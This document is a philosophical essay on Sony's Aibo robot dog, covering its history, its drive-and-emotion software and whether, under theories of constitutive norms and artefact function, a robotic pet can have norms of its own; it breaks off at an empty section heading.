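# Robotic Pets and Norms of Their Own: Sony's Aibo and the Idea of an Artificial Creature

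## What robotic pets are and how Aibo works

A robotic pet is a robot that people keep as a companion in place of an animal. The best known is Aibo, a robot dog that the Japanese electronics company Sony first sold in 1999. Aibo walks, wags its tail, chases a ball and sometimes fails to come when its owner calls. Its designers gave it drives and moods of a kind, so its behavior depends on its internal state as well as on what people ask of it. It is also a consumer product with an off switch. A living dog can be ill or lame whether or not its owner minds. It is a philosophical question whether a machine can fail in a comparable way, by a standard of its own and not only its owner's. Answering it requires some knowledge of what the machine does.

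Several other robots fill the same role. Care homes use Paro, a robotic baby seal, to calm people with dementia. Lovot, which Kaname Hayashi designed in 2018, looks vaguely like a penguin and is meant to ask for cuddles. According to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Giappone in lutto per lo stop alle vendite di un cane robot* (2026), it has a warm body, makes baby-like noises instead of speaking, and reacts to its owner's mood, but it also maps the home and can warn that someone is at the door. The article's list of "AI animals" also includes Qoobo, a cushion with a tail, and Nekojita FuFu, a tiny cat, shown by the Japanese firm Yukai Engineering in January 2025, that blows on hot drinks to cool them. FuFu has a job in the ordinary sense, and fails at it if the drink stays scalding, but an equivalent job for Aibo is harder to name.

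### History and models

Toshitada Doi began work on robots at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in 1994, together with the artificial intelligence researcher Masahiro Fujita. They chose entertainment for a practical reason. Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues (2003) explain in *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発* ("Development of Entertainment Robot AIBO") that safety and reliability stood in the way of useful autonomous robots for the home, and that a robot meant to entertain could avoid both problems. Speech recognition and machine vision were then too immature for critical work, but Fujita thought the same limited abilities could be attractive in a pet. When a robot pet misses a command, it does little harm and may even charm its owner. Fujita also wanted behaviour complex or unexpected enough that people would go on watching the robot and looking after it.

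An early prototype looked rather like a monkey and could track a yellow ball, shake hands, throw karate strikes and sleep. Sony announced a small four-legged prototype in 1997, and Fujita and Hiroaki Kitano published a paper on its development in 1998. The first product, the ERS-110, went on sale over the internet in June 1999 at 250,000 yen in Japan and 2,500 dollars in the United States. Pransky (2001), in *AIBO*, reports that Japanese buyers took 3,000 robots in 20 minutes and American buyers took the other 2,000 within four days. An industry survey had forecast 1,000 installations of entertainment robots and a few related types for all of 1999–2002. For a second batch of 10,000 that November, Sony received 135,000 orders, made on a form called an "adoption agreement", and chose the customers at random.

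Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006 to improve its profits. It later stopped repairs too, and some owners held funerals for robots they could no longer get repaired. Sony brought the line back in January 2018 with the ERS-1000, whose software uses cloud computing "to develop the dog's personality" (Fortune, 2017).

| Model | On sale from | Features |
|---|---|---|
| ERS-110 | 1999 | Instincts, emotions, growth, learning from praise and scolding; commands by musical tones |
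| ERS-210 | 2000 | Adds speech recognition |
| ERS-7 | 2003 | Adds a sleep instinct; starts as an adult unless the owner chooses a puppy; can dock itself to recharge |
| ERS-1000 | 2018 | Adds memories stored in the cloud and recognition of up to 100 faces |

Sales figures are uncertain. eNCA's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy 'aibo'*, an Agence France-Presse story, reports sales of more than 150,000 for the models up to 2006 and 20,000 for the ERS-1000 in its first six months. But The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) notes that Sony has not disclosed how many it has sold.

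On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling the ERS-1000 in Japan once stocks ran out. American sales were to continue, and OKDiario's *Todos los nacidos en los 90 tuvieron este juguete en su casa* (2026) reported that the robot was still in Sony's US store afterwards. A later Associated Press story, the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s dog robot can’t do chores but offers companionship* (2026), describes Aibo as sold out and no longer in production, so the American stock has apparently gone as well. In late 2026 Sony still supports the robot. Under the terms that OKDiario relays, it maintains the basic and premium cloud plans and the owner's app, offers repairs, and sells parts and accessories. This support is important because the ERS-1000 relies on Sony's servers for much of what it does.

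Sony also runs an "adoption program" through which owners who have to part with an Aibo can donate it. The company repairs and upgrades the robot before placing it in a hospital or other facility. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who oversees the program, told the Associated Press that owners feel as though they were sending off their own child.

### How the robot produces behaviour

In its manuals, Sony refers to Aibo's instincts, emotions and desires. These are stored numbers that the software continually updates in response to sensor readings, the robot's own movements and the passage of time. For convenience, the account below uses the same words to refer to these numbers.

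According to Sony (1999), the ERS-110 senses its surroundings with a colour camera, stereo microphones, an infrared range finder and touch sensors. It also has acceleration and rotation sensors that help it balance and get up after a fall. Sony built colour detection into a custom chip so that the robot could find, follow and kick a coloured ball in real time. Hearing was harder, and the first model responded to musical tones because it could pick them out even with a television on. The engineers added speech recognition to the ERS-210 but chose not to let it speak. It echoes only the loudness and pitch of the owner's voice, which, as Fujita and colleagues (2003) explain, keeps owners from expecting it to understand too much.

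According to Doi, quoted by Pransky, the early Aibo has four instincts, or drives: to interact with people, to search for favourite objects, to move around and to recharge its battery. *A psychological peek into your robot*, a page from a Sony manual on ManualsOnline, describes what triggers each one. After a long time alone, the robot looks for someone to play with. If it has seen neither its favourite colours nor any movement for a while, it looks for something new, and if it has been idle, it starts to walk about. When the battery runs low, it adopts a "charging posture", which serves as a signal for the owner to put it on the charger. Sony's manual for the later ERS-7, *It's a robot, but it develops*, adds sleep as a fifth instinct.

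Aibo has six emotions built on its instincts. Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues, in *Entertainment Robot AIBO*, list them as joy, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust (Doi calls the last one discontent). Their values change with how well the drives are satisfied. Praise or a satisfied desire raises joy, an unsatisfied desire raises sadness and anger, and barking lowers anger again.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who worked with Sony on a controller for Aibo modelled on the behaviour of dogs, describes a more compact scheme in *Moving Up the Food Chain*. It places the six emotions in a space of three dimensions: pleasantness, arousal and confidence. Pleasantness is high as long as internal variables such as "hunger" stay within a regulated range. Arousal depends on a daily rhythm and on unexpected events, and confidence depends on how much certainty the software assigns to what it has recognised.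 This was a research system, and the software sold to the public may differ from it in detail.

Arkin's controller then selects a behaviour based on the external stimuli that can trigger behaviours and the current values of the internal variables. The simplest example in his article is another robot, a six-legged machine modelled on a praying mantis. It stores three numbers, for hunger, fear and sex drive. Hunger and sex drive rise steadily with time, hunger twice as fast. Fear stays at zero until the robot sees a green object, which stands for a predator, and then jumps to a high preset value. Certain orange objects stand for prey, and reaching one resets hunger to zero. The robot heads for an orange object when hunger is high but ignores the same object when it has just "eaten". Someone who watched only the robot and the object could not tell why the behaviour had changed, because the change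 depends on the stored hunger value.

Aibo's repertoire is much larger and less predictable. Fujita and colleagues (2003) describe a library of movements, most of them composed by hand with an editing tool. They also describe modules in which the robot passes from one state to the next with certain probabilities, so it can act differently in the same situation.

Praise and scolding change those probabilities through reinforcement learning. The touch sensor registers whether someone is petting the robot or hitting it, and the software treats petting as a reward and hitting as a penalty. If the owner strokes Aibo after it offers a paw, it becomes more likely to offer the paw in similar circumstances; if the owner smacks it, it becomes less likely to. Over months, this training shapes what Doi calls the robot's "character", a table of numbers that links sensor readings to internal values and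 internal values to actions. He says that an Aibo that gets plenty of attention becomes active and lovable, while a neglected one becomes lazy and stops reacting to people. The early models stored all this on a removable memory stick, and Doi points out that anyone who analysed it could tell at once how the owner had raised the robot.

Growing up is partly a separate mechanism. Doi describes four stages (baby, child, youth and adult), and the robot moves through them depending on how many hours it has run and how its owner has treated it. The engineers' paper explains that the robot grows as the modules holding its possible states and transitions are updated over time. The programmers therefore wrote both the puppy's clumsiness and the changes that remove it. The ERS-7 starts as an adult by default, so its owner can skip the earlier stages.

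The ERS-1000 seems to work in much the same way, but its learning is now tied to the cloud. Fortune (2018) reports that the robot responds better to people who have petted it and that the behaviour its users encourage shapes its personality. Sony's *ヘルプガイド* (help guide) for the model gives instructions for switching the robot off and forcing it to shut down in an emergency, followed by chapters on its desires and feelings, its growth and its personality.

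### What Sony has said about Aibo

Sony's sales material has always tended to present Aibo as a creature. The 1999 launch release announced a robot that acts "according to its own judgement" and "incorporates emotions such as happiness and anger", with instincts such as a need for companionship. Yosh Kambe of Sony Marketing, whose job title was "AIBO keeper", told Pransky that living with such robots was "not just playing with toys - it's more serious". Sony's *AIBO Brochure* for a later version of the ERS-7 promised a unique individual that could be happy, sad, afraid, surprised and angry, and would become "your best friend". Sony's *Entertainment Robot “aibo” Announced* (2017) said that the ERS-1000 could form an emotional bond with members of the household. The Associated Press found that people at Sony still avoid the word "product" when they talk about it.

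Sony's engineers were more careful when they wrote for other engineers. The 2003 paper says that the architecture gives users the impression that the robot has instincts and emotions, which encourages them to empathise with it. Arkin calls the illusion of life one of the main goals of entertainment robotics. He also declines to say where in the animal kingdom emotions begin, so his own use of the word commits him to very little. The engineers are more reliable on what is inside the machine, and they describe a system of variables designed to look like a temperament. But Kambe also said that Sony's researchers knew the limits of a machine and had no wish to compete with real animals.

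### A low battery and a calling owner

Suppose an early Aibo is running out of power when its owner calls it from across the room. Going to the owner competes with taking up the charging posture. Arkin gives no weights for Aibo, so the numbers here are invented, and the example uses simple addition in place of whatever the real software does.

If the desire for company is 0.5 and the owner's call adds 0.4, going to the owner scores 0.9. When the battery is nearly full, the need to recharge might be 0.2, so the robot comes. An hour later the battery is almost empty and the need to recharge has risen to 0.95, so the robot takes its charging posture instead. To the owner, the dog seems to have heard the call and not to care.

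Training could have reversed the result. If the owner had often praised the robot for coming when called, that behaviour's score might have risen by 0.1 to 1.0, enough to win despite the low battery. Chance could also change the result if the software chose behaviours in proportion to their scores instead of always taking the highest. The untrained robot would then take up the charging posture about 51% of the time and go to its owner the other 49%. A designer who wanted to avoid such close contests could replace the stored drive with a fixed rule. Arkin notes that Grey Walter's robot "turtle" of the late 1940s worked this way, avoiding light unless it needed a recharge.

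Because the desire for company has gone unsatisfied, the robot's values for sadness and anger also rise. If the annoyed owner smacks the robot, it becomes a little less likely to adopt the charging posture next time, even though the posture was a request for the owner's help.

When an Aibo ignores its owner's call, has anything gone wrong, and by whose norm? Calling this a failure means applying a norm, a standard by which a thing or an act counts as succeeding or failing, and there are several candidates for whose norm it might be. The owner wanted Aibo to come, and it did not. But the software ran as its programmers intended, Fujita had wanted a pet that people could not fully predict, and Fortune counts disobeying among the ERS-1000's normal responses to a command. If a broken microphone had been the cause, a repair technician would have found a fault, but the owner could not tell the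 two cases apart by watching. If the battery runs flat, the owner loses an evening's entertainment, while it is much less clear that Aibo loses anything.

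## What a constitutive norm is and how it differs from an owner's wish

An owner may be disappointed when her Aibo ignores her call, but her disappointment does not show that the robot has fallen short of a norm. The philosopher David L. Thompson, in *Norms of Life* (2012), defines a norm as a principle that divides things into two unequal classes, those that accord with it and those that do not. Sorting robots by whether they weigh more than one kilogram also produces two classes, but they are not unequal in this sense, because a robot is no worse for being heavier. A norm also differs from a description of what usually happens. If nine in ten Aibos from one production run limped, limping would be usual but still a fault. Thompson makes the same point about grammar, noting that people constantly utter malformed sentences without changing the rules of English.

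The American philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule in *Speech Acts* (1969) and returned to them in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Some rules regulate an activity that could go on without them. For example, people could drive, if dangerously, without a rule that they drive on the right. Other rules, such as those of chess, make the activity itself possible. Pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as moving a bishop only because the rules of chess make it so. Searle gives such rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C".

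Norms can be regulative or constitutive. A regulative norm is a rule people impose on something that would be the same kind of thing without it. If a family decides that its Aibo must stay off the stairs, an Aibo on the stairs breaks the family's rule, but there is nothing wrong with it as an Aibo. A constitutive norm is part of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is.

An owner's wish may not be a norm at all. Suppose she wants Aibo to dance at four o'clock and lie still at five. This is a whim. She may change it when she likes, and it applies to the pet only while she has it. One way to tell a whim from a norm is to ask what mistakes people can make with it. An owner with a rule about stairs can misapply it, for instance by scolding Aibo for standing on the landing. With a whim, she can be wrong about what the robot did, but hardly about whether it displeases her. Thompson takes a related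 point from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. People who punish a speaker for saying "wolf" uphold the word's meaning only if they do so when there is no wolf. Punishing him at random would establish no rule. Likewise, an owner who smacks her Aibo at random will change its behaviour but will not give it a norm.

### What makes a heart a heart

Thompson's main example of a constitutive norm is the heart. Its function is to pump blood, and he argues that this function makes it a heart, rather than adding a norm to an existing organ. The material does not matter, so an artificial heart that pumps blood is a heart.

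"Function" here means what a part or device is supposed to do, which can differ from what it actually does. Thompson gives the example of his burglar alarm, which has never functioned because nobody has broken in, yet has carried out its function perfectly by staying silent. Similarly, a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, which is why its stopping is a failure.

He then imagines that something shaped like a heart and able to pump appears by a miracle in outer space. He says it would not be a heart, because it would have no blood to pump. A red liquid supplied for the purpose would not be blood, because blood carries nutrients to tissues and there would be no tissues. Making a heart would require making a whole body. Thompson also requires a history, since organs have functions because ancestors with such organs survived better. A thing therefore cannot have a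 norm by itself. *Becoming a Self* (Thompson, 2023) accordingly defines a norm as the role that an entity should play in the system that defines it.

This allows Thompson to separate norms inside a system from norms that apply to the whole system from outside. English grammar, for example, requires "dogs run" and rules out "dogs runs". Human biology, which is outside English, makes the loss of language a defect in a human being, but it does not determine how English verbs agree with their subjects. In Thompson's view, outside norms may determine whether such a system should exist, but they do not determine the rules within it, because those rules depend too much on accidents of history, such as the arrival of French-speaking Normans in England.

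An Aibo is a system in this sense, and its parts have norms. A leg motor is supposed to move the leg when the software sends a signal. On a workbench the same motor would still turn, but it would no longer have that role. Whether the whole robot is supposed to do anything, however, depends on some larger system, and the obvious candidates are Sony's business and the owner's household. The gap that Thompson finds between outer and inner norms is also much narrower in a product than in a language, because Sony's engineers chose each part's role to serve the purpose of the whole robot, while nobody designed English grammar to serve human survival.

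### Bad houses and impossible moves

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), uses the term "constitutive standard" for a standard that applies to a thing because of what it is. Her example is a house. A house is a habitable shelter, so one that lets in rain is a bad house. The standard applies even to a builder who does not care about rain, because anyone who sets out to build a house takes it on. By contrast, painting a house a colour the neighbours dislike does not make it a worse house.

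John Haugeland, another American philosopher, gives a stricter account in *Having Thought* (1998), which Henry Jackman examines in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Haugeland starts with a chess player, who needs what he calls mundane skills, such as recognising the pieces, moving them and seeing that a king is in check. She also needs constitutive skills, which let her tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules.

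Haugeland thinks a person can be wrong about an object only if they have both kinds of skill. Suppose someone sees a deer across a field, then walks closer and sees a cow. Only a person who holds to the standard that deer do not turn into cows will find that the two sightings conflict and have a reason to reject one. If later looks also show a cow, they outweigh the single sighting of a deer, and the person can conclude that the first sighting was a mistake.

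Haugeland contrasts such cases with things that exist by custom alone, such as greetings and dance steps. If everyone in a village takes a bow to be the proper greeting, then it is, and they cannot all be mistaken, as they could be about an objective matter. This is a useful test for robotic pets. Every owner and engineer might be wrong about whether an Aibo's distance sensor works. It is much harder to see how they could all be wrong in thinking Aibo good company, if that just means people enjoy having it around.

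According to Jackman, Haugeland accepts that there are strictly no illegal chess moves. A "rook" that does not meet the standards for rooks is no longer a rook, and the players must either put things right or give up the game. Jackman objects that this view fits games better than the rest of the world. If all cats turned out to have been robots all along, Haugeland's view would imply that there had never been any cats, while Jackman thinks that people would simply have learned that they were wrong about what cats are. Similarly, if rationality is constitutive of beliefs in Haugeland's sense, nobody can have an irrational set of beliefs, yet most people do.

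This dispute matters for machines because machines break down. If a thing had to meet its constitutive norm to be what it is, it could never fail by that norm and could only turn into something else. Thompson explains that Korsgaard's leaking house is still a house because the norm has to apply to the thing, but the thing only has to satisfy it enough of the time. How much is enough varies. A pocket calculator that gets even a few sums wrong is useless, whereas a speaker can make many errors before others dismiss what she says as gibberish. On this view, an Aibo with a seized leg is a defective Aibo, but an empty plastic shell of the same shape is not an Aibo. Thompson borrows a similar example from Aristotle, in which the stone eye of a statue is an eye in name only.

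But a constitutive norm may still be borrowed from people rather than belong to the thing itself. A house is a worse house when its heating fails, but only the people inside suffer. A robotic pet is by definition something people keep for company, so providing company is a constitutive norm for it, and that norm refers directly to what people want. If the robot had a norm of its own, it could fail by that norm regardless of what its owner or maker wanted.

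### Thompson on machines

Thompson is willing to count an artificial heart as a heart, but he seems not to have written about artificial animals. *Norms of Life* states that its subject is all life, artificial life included, but does not discuss artificial life after that. None of the first 30 publications in his list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, mentions robots in its title or abstract. One abstract compares the self to a computer program, because changes to either affect how it will respond later. *The Constitution of Objects by Systems* comes a little closer. It argues that even lifeless systems may make their components what they are, and its examples include sand dunes and swarms, natural or artificial.

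Only *Becoming a Self* discusses artificial intelligence at any length. Thompson begins with a pocket calculator that displays 5 as the sum of two and two. This output results from the calculator's electronics just as a 4 would, and it is wrong only by the norms of arithmetic, which the calculator did not establish. If the error comes from bad programming, the programmer is responsible. Thompson thinks that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess through machine learning, differs from the calculator. Its programmers supplied the rules of chess but not the strategies, which they could discover only by watching it play. He concludes that AlphaZero devised the strategies itself and that they are its "own norms" for what its moves should be.

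This conclusion comes too quickly. A strategy describes how AlphaZero plays, and if the program began to play differently, one could just as well say that its strategy had changed as that it had broken a norm. Thompson would have a better case if a memory fault made the program play a move that its own evaluation ranked last. The program would then fall short of a standard that no programmer had written. But the evaluation is good or bad only because it helps or hinders winning, and the programmers set that goal. Aibo's "character" table raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Sony's engineers could not predict what a particular owner's robot would learn to do, but they decided that it should learn from petting and blows.

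Elsewhere in the book, however, Thompson writes that a god could cause an amoeba to pursue food but could not make it the case that the amoeba should pursue it, because only the history of the species can do that. Sony's position is rather like the god's. It can build a robot that chases a ball, but it is less clear what would make it true that the robot should chase it.

### An Aibo stops chasing its ball

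Suppose an Aibo that usually chases its coloured ball stops halfway and stands still. People might say at least five things about it.

The owner may simply be annoyed, which requires only that she wanted a game and is not getting one. If the phone rings at that moment, she may be glad the robot has stopped, although nothing about the robot has changed.

To judge whether an Aibo falls short of its specification, a repair technician needs to know what that model should do and have a way to compare this robot with it. A worn motor would count as a fault even if the owner had grown fond of her slow dog. The technician has to know the design to tell such a fault from a deliberate pause, because Sony built pauses into Aibo. Judith Donath explains in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* that Aibo responds rapidly to a loud sound but waits before some other responses, as if it were deliberating.

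A programmer may call the stop a bug, even if every part of the robot works and the software runs exactly as written, on this Aibo and on every other one with the same version. For example, the code might lower the robot's interest in the ball each time the camera detects it, when the programmers meant to raise it. To call this a bug, one has to know what they were trying to achieve. If they decide that a dog that tires of its ball is more lifelike, the same code becomes a feature.

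Someone who knows the robot well may say that it is acting out of character. This remark assumes that the robot has an individual history, since an Aibo with a different upbringing might never have taken to the ball. Whether the remark also assumes a norm is doubtful. In Thompson's account, a person's character consists of commitments, so someone who has decided to be kind and then acts cruelly has failed to be herself. Aibo's character only makes some behaviour more probable. If the robot chases the ball nine times out of ten, and each throw is independent of the others, there is a 65% chance that it will refuse at least once in ten throws. Such a refusal is as much in character as the chases. If the robot permanently stopped chasing the ball, its character would have changed, but we would need a further reason to say that it ought to have stayed the same.

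Or someone may say that the robot is worse off. This presupposes that Aibo has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for the robot itself, whether or not it feels anything. Its stored value for sadness may have risen because it is no longer playing, but we would still need an argument that a higher number is bad for the robot. A living dog that stops chasing balls may have arthritis, and if it does, it is worse off even if its owner prefers a quieter dog. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Korsgaard notes that someone who performs the human function well may be a good human being, and that we can still ask whether being one is good for her. Likewise, an Aibo in perfect order is a good Aibo, but it does not follow that being in perfect order is good for Aibo.

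### An argument that Aibo has no norms of its own

The annoyance, the specification and the bug all lead back to what some person wanted. This suggests a general argument, reconstructed here, that none of these philosophers states in this form.

1. A norm is a thing's own only if the thing can fail by it whatever its owner or maker wants.
2. Every norm by which an Aibo can fail comes from its maker's or owner's purposes.
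3. Norms that come from someone's purposes lapse or change when those purposes do.
4. So an Aibo has no norms of its own.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premises 2 and 3 imply that any norm that applies to an Aibo would lapse or change if Sony and the owner came to want something else, and premise 1 implies that such a norm is not the Aibo's own.

Bryson (2010) expresses the outlook behind premise 2. She points out that robots exist only because people deliberately decide to create them, and she regards them as essentially in our service. But deciding to create something does not settle every norm that will apply to it, as the case of parents and children shows. Premise 2 would be false if a robotic pet could also get norms from its descent, from maintaining itself or from a community of owners. Premise 3 is also open to doubt, since a twenty-year-old Aibo can still have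 a broken leg even though Sony stopped repairing that model long ago.

### Testing the first premise

Premise 1 is part of the definition of a thing's having a norm of its own, so we can test it by checking whether it fits cases outside robotics. Chess and promises both seem not to fit.

The norm that a bishop moves diagonally makes the piece a bishop. Without it there would be only a carved piece of wood. The norm does not depend on what the owner of the set wants, so an owner who is losing cannot make her bishop move straight ahead by wanting it to. But chess players collectively made the game, and they can change it. The bishop's medieval predecessor jumped exactly two squares diagonally, and players gave the piece its present move in the late fifteenth century. If the players count as its makers, the bishop's norm depends on what its makers want, and premise 1 implies that the norm is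 borrowed.

The word "own" seems to have two meanings here. The diagonal move is the bishop's own in that it distinguishes bishops from rooks, but not in the sense that matters for Aibo, because it would stop applying if the players dropped it. This reading is more plausible than treating the bishop as a counterexample to the view that constitutive norms automatically belong to the things they constitute.

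Promises are harder to accommodate. Thompson treats them as a central case of norms that belong to a self. Someone who promised yesterday to hand over $10 has bound herself, and she is still bound if she stops wanting to pay. This agrees with premise 1, but the person she promised can release her. Suppose a girl promises her mother, who is one of her makers, that she will be home by six. If her mother then says that seven will do, and the girl comes home at half past six, she has not failed. The commitment seems to be the girl's own, yet whether she fails depends on what her maker wants.

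One could try to save the premise by writing the exception into the norm, so that the girl should be home by six unless her mother lets her off. That norm holds whatever the mother wants, and if she changes her mind, only what it requires that evening changes. But the same move works for a robot. Whatever its owner wants, Aibo can fail to meet the norm "Do whatever your owner wants", and nobody would accept that as a norm of Aibo's own.

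Sony could abolish Aibo's norm of obedience by replacing it with a taste for mischief, and ignoring its owner would then not make Aibo any worse. The mother can waive a particular promise, but she cannot stop her daughter's promises from being binding just by wanting to. Premise 1 should therefore be that a norm is a thing's own only if it would still apply when the owner or maker no longer wanted it to, even if what it requires on a given day depends on what they want. This version is compatible with both chess and promises.

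Independence of this kind may not be enough to make a norm a thing's own. An artificial heart that stops has failed, whatever its manufacturer intended and even if the patient no longer cares. But the failure is bad for the patient, not for the heart, and on Thompson's account the norm exists because of the heart's role in the patient's body. This doesn't affect the argument about Aibo, in which independence is only a necessary condition. The example still shows that a manufactured thing can be subject to a norm that its makers cannot repeal.

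### Judging the pet and treating the pet

Suppose the annoyed owner kicks the Aibo that has stopped chasing its ball. Whether the robot had failed, and by what norm, is a separate question from whether she should have kicked it. The four-step argument concerns only the norms by which Aibo itself succeeds or fails, which people easily confuse with the norms for how they should treat it. A painting has no norms of its own, but it would be wrong to slash one in a museum. A dandelion has a better claim than a painting to a norm of its own, because it can wither regardless of what the gardener wants, yet few people think that weeding wrongs it.

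Some reasons for treating a robot well don't depend on the robot having norms of its own. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, note that Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it would lead to morally questionable attitudes in people. They also cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who similarly favours rights for robots because people would then be more likely to remain virtuous towards others. If these arguments are sound, they apply to an Aibo whose norms are all borrowed.

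A robot's origin also doesn't decide how people may treat it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if artificial beings were like humans in every morally relevant respect, people would owe them similar consideration, and probably something extra for having created them. Aibo is nothing like that, but the example shows that one can accept that people made a thing for their own purposes and still ask what they owe it. Bryson's advice to regard robots as servants is also separate from premise 2. She worries that people will otherwise assign responsibility to the wrong party and waste resources, and those would be reasons for her advice even if Aibo had a norm of its own.

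The two questions are connected by the idea that Aibo could have a good of its own. If things can go badly for Aibo itself, then a kick might harm the robot as well as Sony's property and the owner's character. We would still need a further argument to show that Aibo is a moral patient, a being that can be wronged.

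## Norms that come from design and use

The argument that Aibo has no norms of its own depends on where its norms come from. The obvious sources are its designers and users. An ordinary computer gets its norms from the same two groups, so the question is what changes when the machine is a pet.

A general-purpose computer's task depends on the program someone loads. Thompson's calculator was wrong to display 5 as the sum of two and two, but a computer would be right to display it in a program that teaches children to spot mistakes. Somebody could write a program that made almost any behavior of the computer correct. One norm still applies under every program, which is that the computer should carry out the instructions it receives. A memory chip that corrupts data is faulty whether the computer is running a spreadsheet or a game. But this norm, like "Do whatever your owner wants", has almost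 no content until a user supplies some.

An Aibo seems different, with one body, a repertoire that Sony fixed, and a history with one household. Frédéric Kaplan, then a researcher at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, examined such differences by comparing 40 everyday objects in *Everyday robotics* (2004). He calls a corkscrew "closed", because it has a single well-defined job, and a computer "open". A robot vacuum cleaner is closed too, but he thinks entertainment robots are open because people can use them for many things, such as playing games. By that measure, Aibo is closer to a computer than to a corkscrew.

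### Body, repertoire and history

Aibo's body bears on norms because it has parts that can fail, such as its leg motors. But a printer has such parts too, and nobody thinks that a paper feed gives a printer norms of its own. Aibo's software is also less closely tied to its body than it appears. Kaplan describes most robots as software agents that control a physical body, and he imagines such agents moving over a wireless network into an identical body or a handheld computer. The ears and tail matter even less, since a dog-shaped case would make a desktop computer look more like a pet without changing how well it computes.

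An off switch is another feature that affects only how alive the machine seems. Donath, in *Artificial Pets*, compares the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a key ring, with similar pets on computer screens. The key-ring pets were far more popular, and she thinks one reason is that owners could not turn them off. Being able to switch a pet on and off broke the illusion that it was alive. Removing Aibo's switch might strengthen the illusion, but it would not change what counts as a fault in its legs or software.

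A fixed repertoire makes norms more specific. A cash machine is an ordinary computer, but because a bank has fixed its program, it can fail in particular ways, such as paying out the wrong sum. Sony fixed Aibo's program too. This narrows what counts as correct, but the purposes of the bank or Sony still determine it.

Kaplan points out that a corkscrew is about as good on the first day as it will ever be, while a notebook becomes more valuable as its owner fills it. An Aibo that has grown up in a family is like the notebook, but its history affects what it ought to do as well as its value to the family. Because Aibo is supposed to learn from praise, one that has been praised for months for offering a paw should now offer it more often. If it doesn't, its learning has failed. Another Aibo whose owners never praised it for this could behave the same way without having failed. A computer fresh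 out of its box has no history that affects what it should do in this way, but a spam filter that has learned what its user deletes does.

### How artefacts get their functions

Artefacts are things that people make for a purpose, and philosophers disagree about what gives them their functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* arranges the theories by how much weight they give to people's intentions. Karen Neander holds that the designer's intention is enough. On her account, an artefact acquires a function as soon as a designer selects it in the hope that it will have a certain effect, even if it has never worked. A bird's wing, by contrast, needed a long history of natural selection to acquire its function.

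One drawback of Neander's account is that intentions confer functions too easily. When someone pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe, the shoe gains the function of hammering, which makes it hard to explain why shoes are supposed to be worn and merely happen to be good for nails. Eaton (2020) goes further in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calling the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed".

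Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start with the user. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions that employs objects to reach a goal, such as filling a pot with water and a filter with grounds to make coffee. A person is justified in ascribing a function to an object, relative to such a plan, if she believes that the object has a certain capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. She must also be able to support these beliefs with some account of how the object works, and must have either passed the plan on to others or received it from someone else with the designer's assurances. Carrying people is a function of a car because it has a place in such a plan, unlike making noise. Some plans also have social backing, usually because recognised designers devised them, and following one of these is proper use. Opening paint cans with a screwdriver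 lacks this backing, so a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener even though it works well enough as one.

Beth Preston gives individual intentions the smallest role. She adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that a plate has the proper function of holding food because people kept making plates after earlier ones had held food well. A plate under a potted plant has only what Preston calls a system function, a role in some arrangement that needs no such history. She accepts that people intend to make plates, but points out that they form this intention only in cultures that already have them. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that biological fitness has no counterpart among artefacts and that philosophers should instead study how people reproduce and use things. A review of her book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* in Notre Dame Philosophical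 Reviews finds it curious that she does not answer sceptics who deny that artefacts have functions at all. If those sceptics were right, a "broken" Aibo would just be one that people no longer liked.

### A doorstop, a footballer and an overnight update

An owner who has lost interest in her Aibo might use it to hold a door open. On Neander's account, her intention immediately gives it that function. Houkes and Vermaas would also accept the function, provided she can explain why the robot is heavy enough and has told someone else about it, but they would not call this proper use. For Preston it is only a system function, because holding doors well was never Sony's reason for building more Aibos. If the door swings shut, the robot has failed as a doorstop but is no worse as an Aibo. It would make little difference if every owner did the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the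 psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that even if people used every flatiron as a doorstop, we would not want to classify flatirons as doorstops.

Robot football is a harder case. In the 2000s university teams reprogrammed Aibos to play in RoboCup, an international robotics competition. The programmers meant the robots to score goals, so on Neander's view scoring is one of their functions, but she would also have to explain what happened to Sony's intention that they amuse a family. Houkes and Vermaas can compare the case to aspirin, which people take in an occasional large dose for pain or a small daily dose to prevent blood clots. The same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. Likewise, the same Aibo could be a good pet and a poor striker. Stopping halfway to the ball may be charming in the living room but a mistake in a match. Teams also share methods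 and play by common rules, so football is much easier to defend as a proper use of an Aibo than holding doors is.

On Preston's theory, playing football is a proper function of a team's software but not of the robot's body. A team copies its software from one robot to the next because the software has played well, whereas Sony went on making the bodies because people bought them as pets. If Sony had kept a model in production mainly for the teams, playing football would have become a proper function of the body too.

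Suppose that an Aibo has always run to the door when its owner comes home, and that an overnight software update makes it wait in its corner until someone calls. If Sony's designers intended the change, then on Neander's view waiting is correct as soon as the update arrives, and running to the door would be a bug. For Houkes and Vermaas, much depends on whether Sony has told anyone. An owner who hasn't heard about the change is still following the old plan, and under that plan her robot has stopped working properly. Preston would have to say that waiting has no proper function at first, because nobody has yet copied it from a successful earlier version. It could gain one if owners liked the new behaviour and Sony kept it in later versions for that reason. Theories like hers generally have trouble with new things, since a prototype that has never worked has no history of success.

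These theories differ over who can change an Aibo's function and how quickly, but in all of them the change comes from what designers, programmers or owners want and do.

### Kaplan's free creatures

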